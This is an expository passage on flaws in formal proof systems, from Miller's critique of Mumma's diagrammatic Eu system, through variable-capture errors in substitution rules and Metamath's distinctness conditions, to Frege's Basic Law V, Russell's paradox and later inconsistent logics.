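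Miller gives two more contradictions, which have other causes. One begins with a drawing of two lines that cross and a third line that meets neither of them on the grid. In the plane, at most one of two crossing lines can be parallel to a third, so the third line must meet at least one of them off the grid, where completing the drawing does not add points. The drawing is provable because it has no circles. A version of Euclid's argument about parallels (Proposition I.30) then shows that the two crossing lines make equal angles with a fourth line drawn through their crossing point. But one of those angles contains the other, so it is also greater than the other.

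The other contradiction comes from using polygons as circles. The rule for drawing a circle requires only a convex polygon that contains the given radius, so the construction stage permits two "circles" with the same centre that cross each other. The first polygon is nearer the centre on one side and the second is nearer on the other, so Eu's rules for lengths make each radius shorter than the other. Another rule carries metric results from the construction stage into the demonstration stage, where ⊥ then follows without any positional rule for drawings. Tightening the demonstration stage would therefore not have prevented the contradiction.

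### Which rules are unsound

Miller lists fifteen unsound rules, six for construction and nine positional, in a system with 49 rules for building proofs. Most fail in the same way as the extension rule, because applying the same operation to equivalent arrangements can produce arrangements that are not equivalent. The list includes the rules for adding a point, joining two points, extending a ray to a line and drawing a circle. The rule for Euclid's parallel postulate has an inequality the wrong way round. Two rules about crossing circles lack an ordinary condition, since their conclusions hold only when one particular circle has the shorter radius.

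Three more rules, for magnitudes, are unsound, apparently because of errors in notation. One of them infers that one part of a polygon has a smaller area than another part, but Mumma presumably meant a smaller area than the whole. The rule for congruent triangles names the wrong angles. Even if corrected, it would apply only to triangles with the same orientation, although Euclid sometimes uses the theorem on mirror images. These errors are easy to fix, but a program using the published rules would have applied them as written.

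A rule can be called unsound only relative to a semantics, and Mumma had not given Eu a formal one. Miller supplied one, in which a collection of points, lines and circles in the plane is a model of a diagram if the two agree on the same six matters on which equivalent diagrams must agree. The list of unsound rules depends on this choice of models, but the derivation of ⊥ uses only Eu's rules and its definition of equivalence, both as Miller restates them. These rules are therefore unsound under any semantics in which the diagram with A, B and C has a model and ⊥ is true in none.

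The drawing with three lines is more open to dispute. It has no model because Miller's semantics treats a line with two arrows as infinite, and a different reading of such lines could give it one. Miller considered this and replied that the infinite reading fits the rules better, because Eu itself refutes the drawing. Miller would instead change the rule that makes every circle-free diagram provable.

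Eu has no rule of explosion, so a contradiction does not let it prove everything, as it normally would. Miller shows that Eu can't prove some simple truths. In the demonstration stage, no rule adds a circle to a diagram that already contains one, so Eu cannot prove that, given a segment, one can draw the two circles of Euclid's first proposition. For similar reasons, it cannot construct a parallel to a given line (Proposition I.31), and it can prove almost none of Book IV, which places polygons in and around circles. Mumma had asked whether Eu proves every claim that holds for ruler-and-compass geometry, and these examples show that it does not.

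Eu may not meet the definition of a formal system, which requires that a machine could check each step. Its construction rule for combining two diagrams requires a combination in which certain new lines avoid certain old points, and such a combination may not exist. Miller's example comes from Desargues' theorem, which says that if the lines joining corresponding corners of two triangles pass through one point, then the three points where corresponding sides meet lie on a line. A line through two of these points therefore cannot avoid the third. A machine without the theorem could search forever, since there are infinitely many equivalent drawings to try. Eu also requires points to have whole-number coordinates, and there is no general procedure for deciding questions about whole numbers. Miller leaves open whether there is a procedure for this rule, but expects that any such procedure would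 sometimes take impractically long.

### A finer equivalence moves the problem

In response to a draft of Miller's paper, Mumma suggested a repair in which completing a drawing also adds the points where objects would cross if extended. This distinguishes the two diagrams with A, B and C, since the extension of AB meets the ray in only one of them.

The same problem then arises one step later. In one diagram, a base 4 units long has an upright at each end, the left one 1 unit high and the right one 2. A second diagram swaps the heights. The uprights are parallel, so extending them produces no crossings, and the base meets each of them only at its foot. The refined definition therefore treats the two diagrams as equivalent. The positional rules allow a new segment joining the tops of the uprights, because the three existing segments form a convex chain. The extensions of the new segment and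 the base meet on the left in the first diagram and on the right in the second. The resulting diagrams are therefore not equivalent under the refined definition, and the contradiction follows as before. Miller makes this point with a similar pair of diagrams.

One could refine the definition again to record the heights of the uprights. But if the equivalence is so fine that it fixes the outcome of every later construction, a diagram represents little more than itself, and a proof about it no longer covers all the figures that Euclid's proposition covers. According to Miller, the difficulty is that one construction applied to one class of figures can have several outcomes, and Eu cannot split a proof into cases. Under any definition of equivalence, a rule that returns only one of several possible outcomes will be unsound.

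The same lack of branching affects the theorems that Eu can state. Mumma formulated Pythagoras' theorem as a claim that begins with a right-angled triangle and ends with the triangle, the squares on its sides and the equation between their areas. In the final diagram, each corner of a square lies on a definite side of the lines through the other squares' sides. These positions vary from one right-angled triangle to another, so the claim doesn't hold for all of them. Drawing the squares in advance gives a true claim for each arrangement, but Euclid couldn't then use the theorem in his next proposition, I.48, because he applies it to a right-angled triangle that he constructs in mid-proof and that has no squares on it yet.

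### How FG branches

Miller's own system, FG, produces every case. In *A Diagrammatic Formal System for Euclidean Geometry*, Miller (2001) builds its diagrams from dots and strokes inside a frame, and the strokes that stand for straight lines may bend. Only topology matters, so two diagrams are equivalent if they have the same network of dots and strokes, with the strokes leaving each dot in the same clockwise order and each separate piece of the network lying in the same region. Further conditions exclude pictures that bent strokes would allow but geometry does not, such as two lines meeting twice or a line meeting a circle three times.

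A construction rule in FG returns an array containing every well-formed diagram, up to equivalence, that could result from the step. An arrangement in the plane is a model of the array if it is a model of at least one diagram in it. The rule for joining two points is sound because one can draw the segment in any model of the original diagram, and the result is a model of some diagram in the array. For each diagram in the array, the prover then has to reach the conclusion or show that the case is impossible.

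Proposition I.22, which builds a triangle from three given lengths, illustrates the method. Euclid draws two circles and takes a point where they cross. He requires any two of the lengths together to be greater than the third, but his text covers only one arrangement of the circles. With branching, a prover lists all the ways the circles can lie relative to each other and the base line. In each case, either the circles cross and give the triangle, or one of the inequalities fails and the case is ruled out. Miller sees no way to represent this proof in Eu.

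The drawback is the number of cases. In one small example, joining two points gives nine diagrams, a count that Miller confirmed with CDEG, a computer program that implements the system. Extending a segment to a line in a diagram with n circles gives at least 2ⁿ cases, because each circle may end up on either side of the line, even if the circles are irrelevant to the proof. For a single case of Euclid's fourth proposition, on congruent triangles, the possible overlaps fill two pages of drawings, and Miller left out others that the system would also generate.

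Lemmas shorten such proofs. A prover can establish a theorem in a diagram with only the relevant objects and then apply it in a larger diagram. Miller proved that anything derivable with lemmas is also derivable without them, though the proof may be exponentially longer. If the diagram has n unrelated components, applying the congruence theorem as a lemma takes one step, while repeating its proof produces at least 2ⁿ cases. Euclid habitually cites the congruence theorem instead of moving one triangle onto another each time. Commentators have taken this as a sign that he distrusted that method, but Miller thinks he may have cited the theorem only because doing so was shorter.

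FG also generates some cases that no straight lines can realise. These extra cases don't make the rule unsound, because they only add alternatives that the prover must deal with, but leaving out a real case would. Deciding whether straight lines and true circles can realise a given diagram is possible in principle but NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all instances.

The number of cases in FG varies considerably between propositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Proposition I.16, on a triangle's outer angle, needs no branching if the prover first extends the triangle's sides to the frame. Proposition I.2 needs a fair amount of branching, because its construction draws two circles and each can lie in several ways around the existing points. In Eu, a prover is meant to confirm the relations that matter in I.2 without looking at the rest. This was the attraction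 of Eu, and Euclid's own text is closer to this approach than to FG's arrays.

### Mumma's reply

The journal version of the criticism, Miller (2012), appeared six years after the dissertation. Mumma submitted an answer in 2013, which was published in 2019 as *The Eu Approach to Formalizing Euclid*. In it, Mumma (2019) describes Miller's findings as technical problems with Eu's formal details and sets out to show how to fix them. Miller (2012) had already granted that a better definition of equivalence and tighter positional rules might make Eu consistent, but predicted that the system would become even weaker and that its construction rules would remain unsound.

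The Stanford Encyclopedia gives some idea of Eu's later form and refers to the 2019 paper for the definitions. Diagrams still lie on a grid, and equations and inequalities guarantee that lines are straight and circles convex. A segment still divides its surroundings into two sides, which it does not do in FG. However, a line with arrows now shows that a segment can be extended, whereas a line in FG represents an infinite line. If the arrows mean only "extendible", the drawing with the three lines need not rule out a meeting point beyond the edge of the grid, and it can have a model.

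According to the encyclopedia, a construction rule in the first stage produces a single drawing, and deriving part of that drawing by a positional rule in the second stage means that every co-exact relation in that part is general. On this reading, a construction rule need not be sound, because it implies nothing about other figures. Miller's contradiction from the crossing polygons shows that a conclusion may then pass from the first stage to the second only if it holds generally. Miller objected that construction rules cut off from the conclusions would no longer be a meaningful part of the system. That seems too harsh, since a drawing can guide a proof without being a premise of it.

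Under this division, the validity of inferences depends entirely on the positional rules, so those rules need a soundness proof. In the summary of the 2019 paper, Mumma claims to remedy the problems Miller identified but does not claim to prove the repaired system sound or consistent. Removing every known contradiction is a weaker result because others may remain, as happened when the first repair removed one pair of diagrams but left another. E, which Mumma developed with Avigad and Dean, has a soundness theorem. It avoids Eu's problem because it has no drawings to substitute for one another and lets a proof split into cases.

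### Luengo's DS1

The same problem arose earlier in DS1, the system in Isabel Luengo's 1995 dissertation, which was the first attempt to formalise the use of diagrams in Euclidean geometry. DS1 also requires drawn lines to be straight, and Miller's 2001 dissertation shows that it is unsound.

Two diagrams in DS1 are copies of each other if they agree on which points lie on which lines, which points lie between which others, and which segments carry marks of equal length. The copies need not agree on which side of a line a point lies. Under DS1's unusual definition of "between", one point lies between two others only if the diagram contains a line through all three. A model has to match the diagram exactly in this respect, so three points with no drawn line through them must not lie on a single line in the model.

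Miller's counterexample uses this last requirement. Equilateral triangles standing on a line L provide three lines that rise from L at 60 degrees. The rules let the prover mark off a point on each of these lines, all at the same distance from L. In the plane, the three points lie on a line parallel to L. But the resulting diagram has no line through them, so by the definition it has no model, although the starting diagram has one.

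The obvious repair is to drop half of the requirement, so that a point lying between two others in the model need not lie between them in the diagram, but then a different rule fails. If one of the three points is redrawn slightly too high, which the definition of a copy permits, a new line through the other two misses it in the diagram, though the line must pass through it in every model. Luengo had also proved that the system is unsound with this change.

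Part of the difficulty is the meaning of the rule for drawing a line, which allows a diagram "just like" the old one with a new line through two points. If "just like" refers to the drawing itself, the rule is not well-defined, because a third point may lie exactly on the new line in one copy and off it in another. Miller found two sound versions of the rule, but both require the prover to survey all the copies of a diagram. There are usually infinitely many copies, and in hard cases the prover might need to know Desargues' theorem beforehand. Miller instead let drawn lines bend, as they do in FG, so that a computer can list the possible outcomes.

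### Drawn and abstract Venn diagrams

Logic diagrams have had a related problem with what counts as the same diagram. Sun-Joo Shin's exact rules for Venn diagrams go back to a dissertation, *Valid Reasoning and Visual Representation* (1991), and form two systems. Venn-I combines Venn's shading with Peirce's x, which marks a member. A line joining several x's means that at least one of the marked regions has a member. Venn-II adds a line between whole diagrams that means "or".

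Scotto di Luzio later pointed out difficulties in these systems. Howse, Stapleton and Taylor write in *Spider Diagrams* that their own approach avoids some of them. Their 2005 system has two levels of syntax. The concrete level covers diagrams as drawn, with curves in the plane, and the abstract level contains only their structure. This remedy suggests that the trouble lay in Shin's formal treatment of drawn curves and regions, not in reasoning with shading and x's. Miller's contradiction in Eu was different because the rules themselves led to a falsehood.

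At the abstract level, a region is a pair of lists, one of the curves it is inside and one of the curves it is outside. The region inside curves B and C and outside A is ({B, C}, {A}), whatever its shape on the page. An abstract diagram consists of the curve labels, the regions present, the shaded regions, and the number of "spiders" in each part. A spider is a mark for one member of a class, and its feet are in the regions where that member might be. At the concrete level, the drawn curves must cross properly and not merely touch, and each region must be in one piece. Each concrete diagram made up of a single frame has exactly one abstract diagram.

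With this arrangement, two drawings count as the same in reasoning when they have the same abstract diagram, so a rule stated at the abstract level cannot give them different results. Howse, Molina, Shin and colleagues (2002) had already argued for separating abstract diagrams from drawings in *Type-syntax and token-syntax in diagrammatic systems*. Howse, Stapleton and Taylor later proved their rules for spider diagrams sound and complete.

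In 1996, Eric Hammer and Norman Danner published an eight-page proof of what they called the full completeness of Shin's rules. Miller (2006), in *A Brief Proof of the Full Completeness of Shin's Venn Diagram Proof*, reduced it to five lines by translating between diagrams and sentences.

A list of regions is enough to describe a Venn diagram because no later rule depends on exactly where the curves run. Adding a new class splits every region in two, whatever the shape of the curves. In geometry, the effect of drawing a line can depend on the exact position of everything already drawn, so a short description of the figure leaves several outcomes possible.

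## Missing conditions on variables and substitution

Miller's first contradiction in Eu came from drawings that counted as the same but behaved differently under a later construction. Formulas can have the same problem. Logicians treat "there is a number y greater than 5" and "there is a number z greater than 5", which differ only in a letter, as the same statement. In symbolic logic, the operation most likely to make such formulas behave differently is substitution, which replaces a variable with something else.

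### Free and bound variables

In "there is a y different from x", the letter x is *free*, meaning that the sentence is neither true nor false until x stands for something. The letter y is *bound* by "there is a y", so it doesn't stand for any particular thing. Phrases such as "for every x" and "there is a y" are *quantifiers*, and each binds its variable throughout the formula it applies to.

In any domain with two or more things, for every x there is a y different from x. A standard rule lets a prover drop "for every x" and replace x with any term. Replacing x with 7 gives "there is a y different from 7", which is true, but replacing x with y gives "there is a y different from y", which is false in every domain. The substituted y was supposed to be free, but it ended up in the scope of "there is a y", and that quantifier *captured* it.

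The rule therefore needs a side condition that no variable in the substituted term becomes bound. Church (1956), in *Introduction to Mathematical Logic*, requires that when b replaces a, no free a lie inside a part of the formula that begins with "for every b". To put y for x in "there is a y different from x", a prover can first change the bound y to z, which gives "there is a z different from x", and then substitute to get "there is a z different from y". Changing a bound letter needs its own condition, because changing y to x would produce "there is an x different from x". Church requires that the new letter not already occur in the part being changed.

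Merging two free variables in a theorem is always sound, although it may weaken the theorem (Hurd 2011, *article format wording about constants*). For example, substituting x for y in x + y = y + x gives x + x = x + x, which is less informative but still true.

### Misstatements of the substitution rule

Early systems of logic also had variables for whole sentences, such as p, and for properties and relations, such as F. A rule let provers replace these by formulas, which bring their own variables with them. One of Church's axioms is:

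if, for every x, p implies F(x), then p implies that F(x) holds for every x.

This is valid because p says nothing about x. Now put F(x) for p, ignoring capture:

if, for every x, F(x) implies F(x), then F(x) implies that F(x) holds for every x.

The first half is trivially true, so the second half follows, which means "if x has property F, then everything does". The quantifier captures the x in the first copy of p but not in the second.

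Replacing F is harder still, because F may occur as F(x) in one place and as F(y) in another. The prover has to adjust the new formula at each place, which is itself a substitution. If F(x) is "there is a y different from x", another of Church's axioms, "if F(x) for every x, then F(y)", again gives a false inference, from "for every x there is a y different from x" to "there is a y different from y".

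Church's historical notes trace the attempts to state this rule correctly. Bertrand Russell's 1908 paper did not make clear whether its axioms were single formulas or patterns with infinitely many instances. If they were single formulas, as his later remarks suggest, the system needed substitution rules that he had not listed. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann's *Grundzüge der theoretischen Logik* (1928), perhaps the first book to present first-order logic as a system in its own right, gave a rule for replacing F that Church calls inadequate. Rudolf Carnap and Willard Van Orman Quine each gave a better version in 1934, but neither was fully correct. According to Church, the first correct version appeared that same year in a book by Hilbert and Paul Bernays, who also pointed out the earlier error.

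Their rule is correct only because their language forbids a quantifier on a variable that is already bound inside the formula the quantifier governs. Church's language allows such formulas, so he could not copy the rule and instead combined Carnap's and Quine's versions. Kurt Gödel's 1934 lecture notes give another version of the rule, for a system with more operators, and Church found that it lacked a condition on bound variables.

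Rosser's 1938 review, *Hilbert and Ackermann on Logic*, notes that the second edition of Hilbert and Ackermann's book, published that year, revised the rules to remove "certain inaccuracies". Rosser also reports that the book proved its axioms consistent but did not prove that everything derivable from them is universally true. Hilbert and Ackermann acknowledged the omission and considered such a proof of the highest importance.

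The consistency proof could not have made up for it. The proof was already in the first edition and, as Church describes it, uses a domain with a single object. Such a domain cannot be used to show that a rule permitting capture is unsound, just as it could not be used to show this for the "every number" rule without its side condition.

Many logicians eventually gave up on the rule. Henkin (1953), in *Banishing the rule of substitution for functional variables*, judged that its conditions had been stated "in error more often than not" and recommended systems that instead replace each axiom with a pattern covering all its instances. Pager (1962), in *An emendation of the axiom system of Hilbert and Ackermann*, disliked the larger set of axioms this produces and tried to make the original approach sound. QEDEQ's *Language and Rules of Predicate Calculus*, written for proof checking by computer,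 uses a simpler but stricter condition, under which a formula may replace p only if its free variables all differ from the bound variables of the formula around it. This blocks some harmless substitutions, but a prover can usually recover them by renaming variables first, and a program can test the condition by comparing two lists.

Textbooks of the 1950s had similar problems with the rules for adding and removing quantifiers. Irving Copi's *Symbolic Logic* (1954) included a no-capture condition, but its rule for generalising was still incorrect. One difficulty arises when a variable occurs twice. Inferring "for every x, F(x, y)" from F(y, y) is invalid, because if F is equality, this leads from y = y to "everything equals y". *Comments on a variant form of natural deduction* (Parry, 1965) words a restriction to exclude such inferences and goes through Copi's successive versions. Copi's 1956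 variant was also incorrect. The 1958 printing of the textbook changed a different restriction and was correct, but combining both changes gives an incorrect system again. Like Hilbert and Bernays's rule, the 1958 restriction worked only with the rules it was written for. Copi's second edition, in 1965, nevertheless used the 1956 approach.

### Expressions that differ only in bound names

The same problems arise with functions. Logicians write λx.x + 1 for the function that takes x to x + 1, and the symbol λ binds x as a quantifier would. Two expressions are *α-equivalent* if renaming bound variables turns one into the other without capture. For example, λx.x and λy.y are α-equivalent because renaming x to y turns the first into the second, and both return their input. But λy.x is a different function that ignores its input and always returns x.

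Proof assistants rely on this relation constantly, and it also has uses outside the kernel. *Automatic Goal Clone Detection in Rocq* (Ghanbari, 2025) uses it to find places where people have proved the same thing twice under different names.

Substituting into α-equivalent expressions must give α-equivalent results, just as adding equal fractions must give equal sums. Plain textual replacement doesn't guarantee this. The expressions λy.x and λz.x are α-equivalent, but replacing x with y turns the first into λy.y, which returns its input, and the second into λz.y, which always returns y. The usual solution is to rename the bound variable to a fresh one before substituting, as the lecture notes *Variable capture* illustrate.

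A kernel can also get the equivalence itself wrong. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, has reported making an error in kernel code that treated λx.x and λy.x as the same. This is enough to make any two things equal:

1. The kernel accepts λx.x = λy.x.
2. Applying both sides to a gives a on the left and x on the right, so a = x.
3. Since x is free and the equation has no premises, any term may replace x, so a = b for any a and b.

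In arithmetic, this includes 0 = 1. A program could make such a mistake by removing λx from one expression and λy from the other, then comparing what remains and finding x in both places. A correct program records that the first x was bound and the second was free. The written definition of α-equivalence already makes this distinction, so a program that fails to make it has a checker gap, whereas the misstated textbook rules were rule gaps.

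People who write proofs by hand avoid the bookkeeping by assuming that all bound variables differ from all free ones, a convention popularised by Henk Barendregt's book on the λ-calculus. In 2008 Urban showed, in *How to Prove False using the Variable Convention*, that this convention can lead to a false conclusion. Urban defines a relation between expressions, written M ↦ M′, by three rules. A variable is related to itself, an application is related to itself, and if M ↦ M′, then λx.M ↦ M′. The last rule strips λ's off the front of an expression.

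Urban then "proves" that if y is not free in M and M ↦ M′, then y is not free in M′. The first two rules cause no difficulty. For the third, suppose y is not free in λx.M. By the convention, y and x are different letters, so y is not free in M, and by the induction hypothesis it is not free in M′. But λx.x ↦ x, and x is free on the right but not on the left.

The mistake is to assume that y differs from x after the rule has removed the λ that binds x. The assumption matters here because λx.x and λy.y are the same function with the bound variable renamed, but stripping them gives x and y. Nominal Isabelle, an extension of Isabelle for reasoning about bound variables, allows the convention in such inductions only under two conditions. The first is that the relation must still hold after any systematic swapping of names. The second, which the stripping rule violates, is that a variable bound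 in a rule may not be free in the rule's conclusion.

### Numbers in place of names

In 1972, Nicolaas de Bruijn proposed a notation that replaces the names of bound variables with numbers. Each number counts the λ's between the variable and the λ that binds it. So λx.x becomes λ.0, λx.λy.y becomes λ.λ.0, and λx.λy.x becomes λ.λ.1. α-equivalent expressions become identical, so a program can compare them symbol by symbol. If free variables keep their names, λy.x becomes λ.x, which differs from λ.0. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle all number their bound variables.

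Capture can still occur through an arithmetic error. Some systems number free variables as well, so a variable's number has to go up by one each time it moves inside another λ. Suppose y is free and has the number 0. Applying λ.λ.1 to it should give λ.1, the function that always returns y. A program that doesn't raise the number gives λ.0, the function that returns its input. Applied to a, the correct result yields y and the faulty one yields a. A kernel that raised the number in one place but not in another could therefore prove a = y, as with Paulson's error.

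Numbering does not enforce every condition on variables, either. The program still has to check the side condition of the "every number" rule separately.

### Distinctness conditions in Metamath

Metamath, a proof language designed by Norman Megill, uses named variables and never renames them. Its checker replaces variables with expressions, symbol for symbol. To make this safe, each axiom and theorem lists the variables that must stay distinct. For instance, the theorem "not every x equals y" requires x and y to be distinct. Without this condition, one could substitute x for y and obtain "not every x equals x", which is false. A contributor to the discussion *Why does this verify?* points out that the condition concerns names, so x and y may still have the same value.

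When a proof cites a theorem, the checker tests whether the theorem's disjointness conditions still hold for the expressions substituted for its variables. If this requires variables of the new theorem to be distinct, the new theorem must list that condition too. Megill's *Verifying Disjoint Variable Restrictions* (2020) gives an example in which a condition is deleted from a theorem about quantifiers. The checker stops at step 15 of the proof and reports the earlier theorem and the two variables that theorem requires to be distinct.

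Adding a distinctness condition is always sound, as Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem ax6v* notes, because it only removes instances. Authors leave out unnecessary conditions to make theorems more general. For example, Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem dvdemo1* states that there is an x such that, if x = y, then z is a member of x. Here x and y must be distinct, but z may coincide with either, so one theorem covers three statements.

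Omitting a necessary condition, by contrast, can let a proof system derive falsehoods. One of Metamath's axioms lets a prover pass from a formula to "for every x" followed by that formula, provided x does not occur in it. Wang (2024), in *dtrucor3*, works out what would follow without this condition. Taking x = y as the formula gives "if x = y, then everything equals y", an instance of the falsehood that variable capture produced from Church's axiom. In a domain with two or more things, not everything equals y, so it would follow that nothing equals y, which is false because y equals itself.

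The checker enforces only the conditions it finds in the file, so whoever writes the axioms has to supply them. Errors in the grammar can also let invalid inferences through. *Why does this verify?* warns against declaring a constant such as 0 to be a set variable. Because 0 contains no variables, the checker counts it as distinct from itself. A prover can then substitute 0 for both x and y in "not every x equals y". The result, "not for every 0, 0 = 0", passes the distinctness check and leads to a contradiction.

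In June 2021, Patrick Brosnan found a missing condition in peano.mm, a Metamath file with axioms for Peano arithmetic. The last axiom defined x < y as "there is a z such that y = x + (z + 1)" but did not require z to be a different variable from x and y (Brosnan, 2021, *0 = 1 (in peano.mm)*). If z is y, the definition reads "there is a y such that y = x + (y + 1)". No such number exists, so x < y is always false. But when z is a separate variable, 0 < 1 is true, because 1 = 0 + (0 + 1). If z is x, x < y holds exactly when y is odd.

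Brosnan used the gap to prove 0 = 1 and then an arbitrary formula. The checker accepted both proofs because every step followed the rules in the file. The next day another user, Jim Kingdon, submitted a correction with the two missing conditions. A third condition, requiring x and y to be distinct, would also have been sound, but then nobody could have used the definition to prove anything about x < x.

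## Axioms and definitions that allow a contradiction

Brosnan could prove 0 = 1 in peano.mm because a definition did not require its variables to be distinct. A system that handles every variable correctly can still be inconsistent if an axiom is too strong or if two definitions depend on each other. The best-known example is *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik*, published in two volumes in 1893 and 1903, in which Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic alone.

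### Basic Law V and Russell's paradox

Frege distinguished concepts, such as "is a prime number", from objects, such as the number 7. Each concept F has an *extension*, εF, which is roughly the set of things that F holds of. An extension is itself an object, so one can ask whether a given concept holds of it. Basic Law V states when two extensions are identical:

εF = εG ↔ ∀x (F(x) ↔ G(x))

Here ↔ means "if and only if" and ∀x means "for every x". For example, "x + 4 = 5" and "x + 2² = 5" have the same extension, because both are true only when x is 1.

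In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about a predicate that applies to exactly those predicates that do not apply to themselves. The letter concerned Frege's first book, from 1879. As Besler, Miszczyński and Sitek (2024) point out in *Frege's Way Out*, Frege himself traced the contradiction in the *Grundgesetze* to Basic Law V. The second volume of that work was about to appear, and Frege added an afterword describing the contradiction.

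Let R(x) mean "x is the extension of some concept that does not hold of x". For instance, R holds of the extension of "is a prime number" because that extension is not a prime number. Let r be the extension of R.

1. Suppose R(r) is true. By the definition of R, there is a concept F such that r = εF and F(r) is false.
2. Since εF = r = εR, Basic Law V implies that F and R hold of the same things. F(r) is false, so R(r) is false.
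3. This contradicts the assumption in line 1, so R(r) is false.
4. By the definition of R, every concept whose extension is r must then hold of r.
5. R is such a concept, so R(r) is true, which contradicts line 3.

Only line 2 uses Basic Law V, and it needs only the implication that concepts with the same extension hold of the same things. The converse, that concepts holding of the same things have the same extension, just means that ε is well-defined, and it does not cause the contradiction.

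The direction of Basic Law V used in line 2 requires any two concepts that differ on some object to have different extensions. If there are two objects, a concept can apply to neither, only the first, only the second, or both, so the law requires four extensions, but there are only two objects to serve as extensions. With n objects it requires 2ⁿ extensions, and a theorem of Georg Cantor shows that there are still too few objects even if there are infinitely many. In the fraction example, an equivalence that was too fine did little harm unless the system also gave non-equivalent things different values, as Basic Law V does with concepts.

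### The missing restriction

The derivation also needs two assumptions that Frege did not state as axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* (1998) shows where they enter. One is that every concept has an extension. This follows from the notation, because εF = εF is an instance of x = x, so something is identical to εF. The other is *comprehension*, the principle that every formula defines a concept. Frege's system contains it as a substitution rule that lets a formula replace F in a theorem.

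Philosophers still disagree about which assumption to blame, but the traditional view is that one must restrict either Basic Law V or comprehension. The formula that defines R quantifies over every concept, including R. If comprehension applies only to formulas that do not quantify over concepts, R cannot be defined this way. Richard Heck proved in 1996 that Basic Law V is consistent with this restricted form of comprehension, and Ferreira and Wehmeier extended the result to a wider class of formulas in *On the Consistency of the ∆11-CA Fragment of Frege's Grundgesetze* (2002).

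Another option is to replace Basic Law V with what is now called Hume's Principle, which Frege derived from it. Under this principle, the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs can be paired off with the Gs. It has the same form as Basic Law V but requires a new object only for each new size. It is true in a model whose objects are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every concept that holds of exactly n objects receives the object n + 1, and every concept that holds of infinitely many receives 0. Two concepts then receive the same object exactly when their members can be paired off.

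According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frege's proofs of the basic laws of arithmetic did not essentially need Basic Law V once Hume's Principle was available. A valid derivation of arithmetic therefore survived the inconsistency, but logicians noticed this only in the second half of the twentieth century.

### Frege's repair

In the afterword, Frege generalised Russell's argument to show that, however one assigns objects to concepts, some two concepts receive the same object but disagree on it. He therefore repaired the law so that εF = εG exactly when F and G agree on every object other than εF and εG. This blocks line 2 of the derivation, because F and R may now disagree on r.

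But the repaired law implies that there is only one object. The following proof shortens an argument by Cook in *Diagonalization, the Liar Paradox, and the Inconsistency of the Formal System*. In it, {a} is the extension of "is identical to a".

1. If {a} = {b}, then a = b. Otherwise "is identical to a" and "is identical to b" would have the same extension but disagree on both a and b. The law allows disagreement only on the shared extension, so a and b would both be that extension.
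2. Let S(x) mean "x is {εF} for some concept F that does not hold of x", and let s be the extension of S. If S({s}) were false, every concept with extension s would hold of {s}. S is one of these concepts, so S({s}) is true.
3. By the definition of S, some concept F has {εF} = {s} and does not hold of {s}. By step 1, the extension of F is s. F and S therefore share the extension s but disagree on {s}, so {s} = s.
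4. Now S and "is identical to s" have the same extension, s, so they agree on everything else. S therefore holds of nothing except s.
5. Suppose there is another object, a. By step 1, {{a}} is not s, so S({{a}}) is false. This means that "is identical to a" holds of {{a}}, so {{a}} = a.
6. The concepts "is identical to a" and "is identical to {a}" can disagree only on a and {a}. These are their own extensions, so the law gives {a} = {{a}}, and hence {a} = a.
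7. Similarly, "is identical to a" and "is identical to s" disagree only on their own extensions, a and s. So {a} = {s}, and a = s after all.

The Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski proved "a = b" from the repaired law in 1938 and sent the two-page proof to a colleague in Münster. He died the next year, and the rest of his notes on the problem burned in the Warsaw Uprising of 1944. Bolesław Sobociński, a former student, published a version from memory, and papers by Willard Van Orman Quine (1955) and Peter Geach (1956) made the result widely known. Besler and colleagues published the original proof in 2024.

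Quine and Geach thought the repaired system was consistent but useless, since a domain with one object satisfies it. Cook shows that Frege's own system is inconsistent. Frege treated sentences as names of two objects, the True and the False, and his variables range over these as well. The system proves that a sentence and its negation name different objects, so there are at least two objects, which contradicts "a = b".

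### Church, Quine and Martin-Löf

Later logicians knew about Russell's paradox and took precautions against it, but some of their systems were inconsistent too.

In *A Set of Postulates for the Foundation of Logic* (1932), Church combined λ-notation for functions with the operations of logic. To avoid the paradoxes, he restricted the law of excluded middle, "A or not-A". In 1935 two of his students, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, proved that every formula of such a system is provable. Haskell Curry published a much simpler argument for systems of this kind in 1942. Let B be any sentence, and let D be the function that takes x to "if x(x), then B". Applying D to itself gives a sentence X that is the same as "if X, then B".

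1. Assume X. Since X is "if X, then B", B follows.
2. Line 1 derives B from X, which proves "if X, then B". But this is X, so X is proved.
3. From X and "if X, then B", B follows.

The argument uses neither negation nor excluded middle, so Church had restricted the wrong principle. The contradiction arose because the system let functions apply to themselves and also had the usual rules for "if". Church kept the λ-notation as a calculus of functions without logic. In 1940 he published a logic in which every expression has a type and no function can take itself as an argument. Isabelle/HOL is based on higher-order logic, which descends from this 1940 system.

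Quine's 1937 set theory, "New Foundations", also restricts formulas by their form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quine's New Foundations* explains that a formula defines a set only if it is *stratified*. A formula is stratified if one can number its variables so that, wherever "u is a member of v" appears, v's number is one higher than u's. The formula "x is not a member of x" fails this test, so Russell's set does not arise.

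*Mathematical Logic* (1940) added *classes*, collections that need not be members of anything. Its axiom for sets required a stratified formula whose free variables stood for sets, but allowed bound variables to range over classes. This let Quine define the natural numbers as whatever belongs to every class that contains 0 and is closed under adding 1. The numbers then formed a set, and induction held for every property. Forster (2026), in *Ordinals in Quine's ML and the Burali-Forti Paradox*, suspects that Quine chose the axiom for this reason.

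The set-existence axiom of Quine's 1940 system also allows the Burali-Forti paradox. Ordinals measure the lengths of *well-ordered* sequences, those in which every non-empty part has a first member. The ordinals below 3 are 0, 1 and 2, which form a sequence of length 3, and in general the ordinals below α should form a sequence of length α. New Foundations has a set of all ordinals but cannot prove this principle, because it is not stratified. In Quine's 1940 system, one can define well-ordered sequences by requiring a first member in every non-empty *class* of their members. The axiom then gives a set of all their lengths, and induction on this set proves the principle. The sequence of all these ordinals has a length, Ω, which is itself one of the ordinals. By the principle, the ordinals below Ω also form a sequence of length Ω, which is a contradiction because a well-ordered sequence cannot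 be as long as a part of it that stops early.

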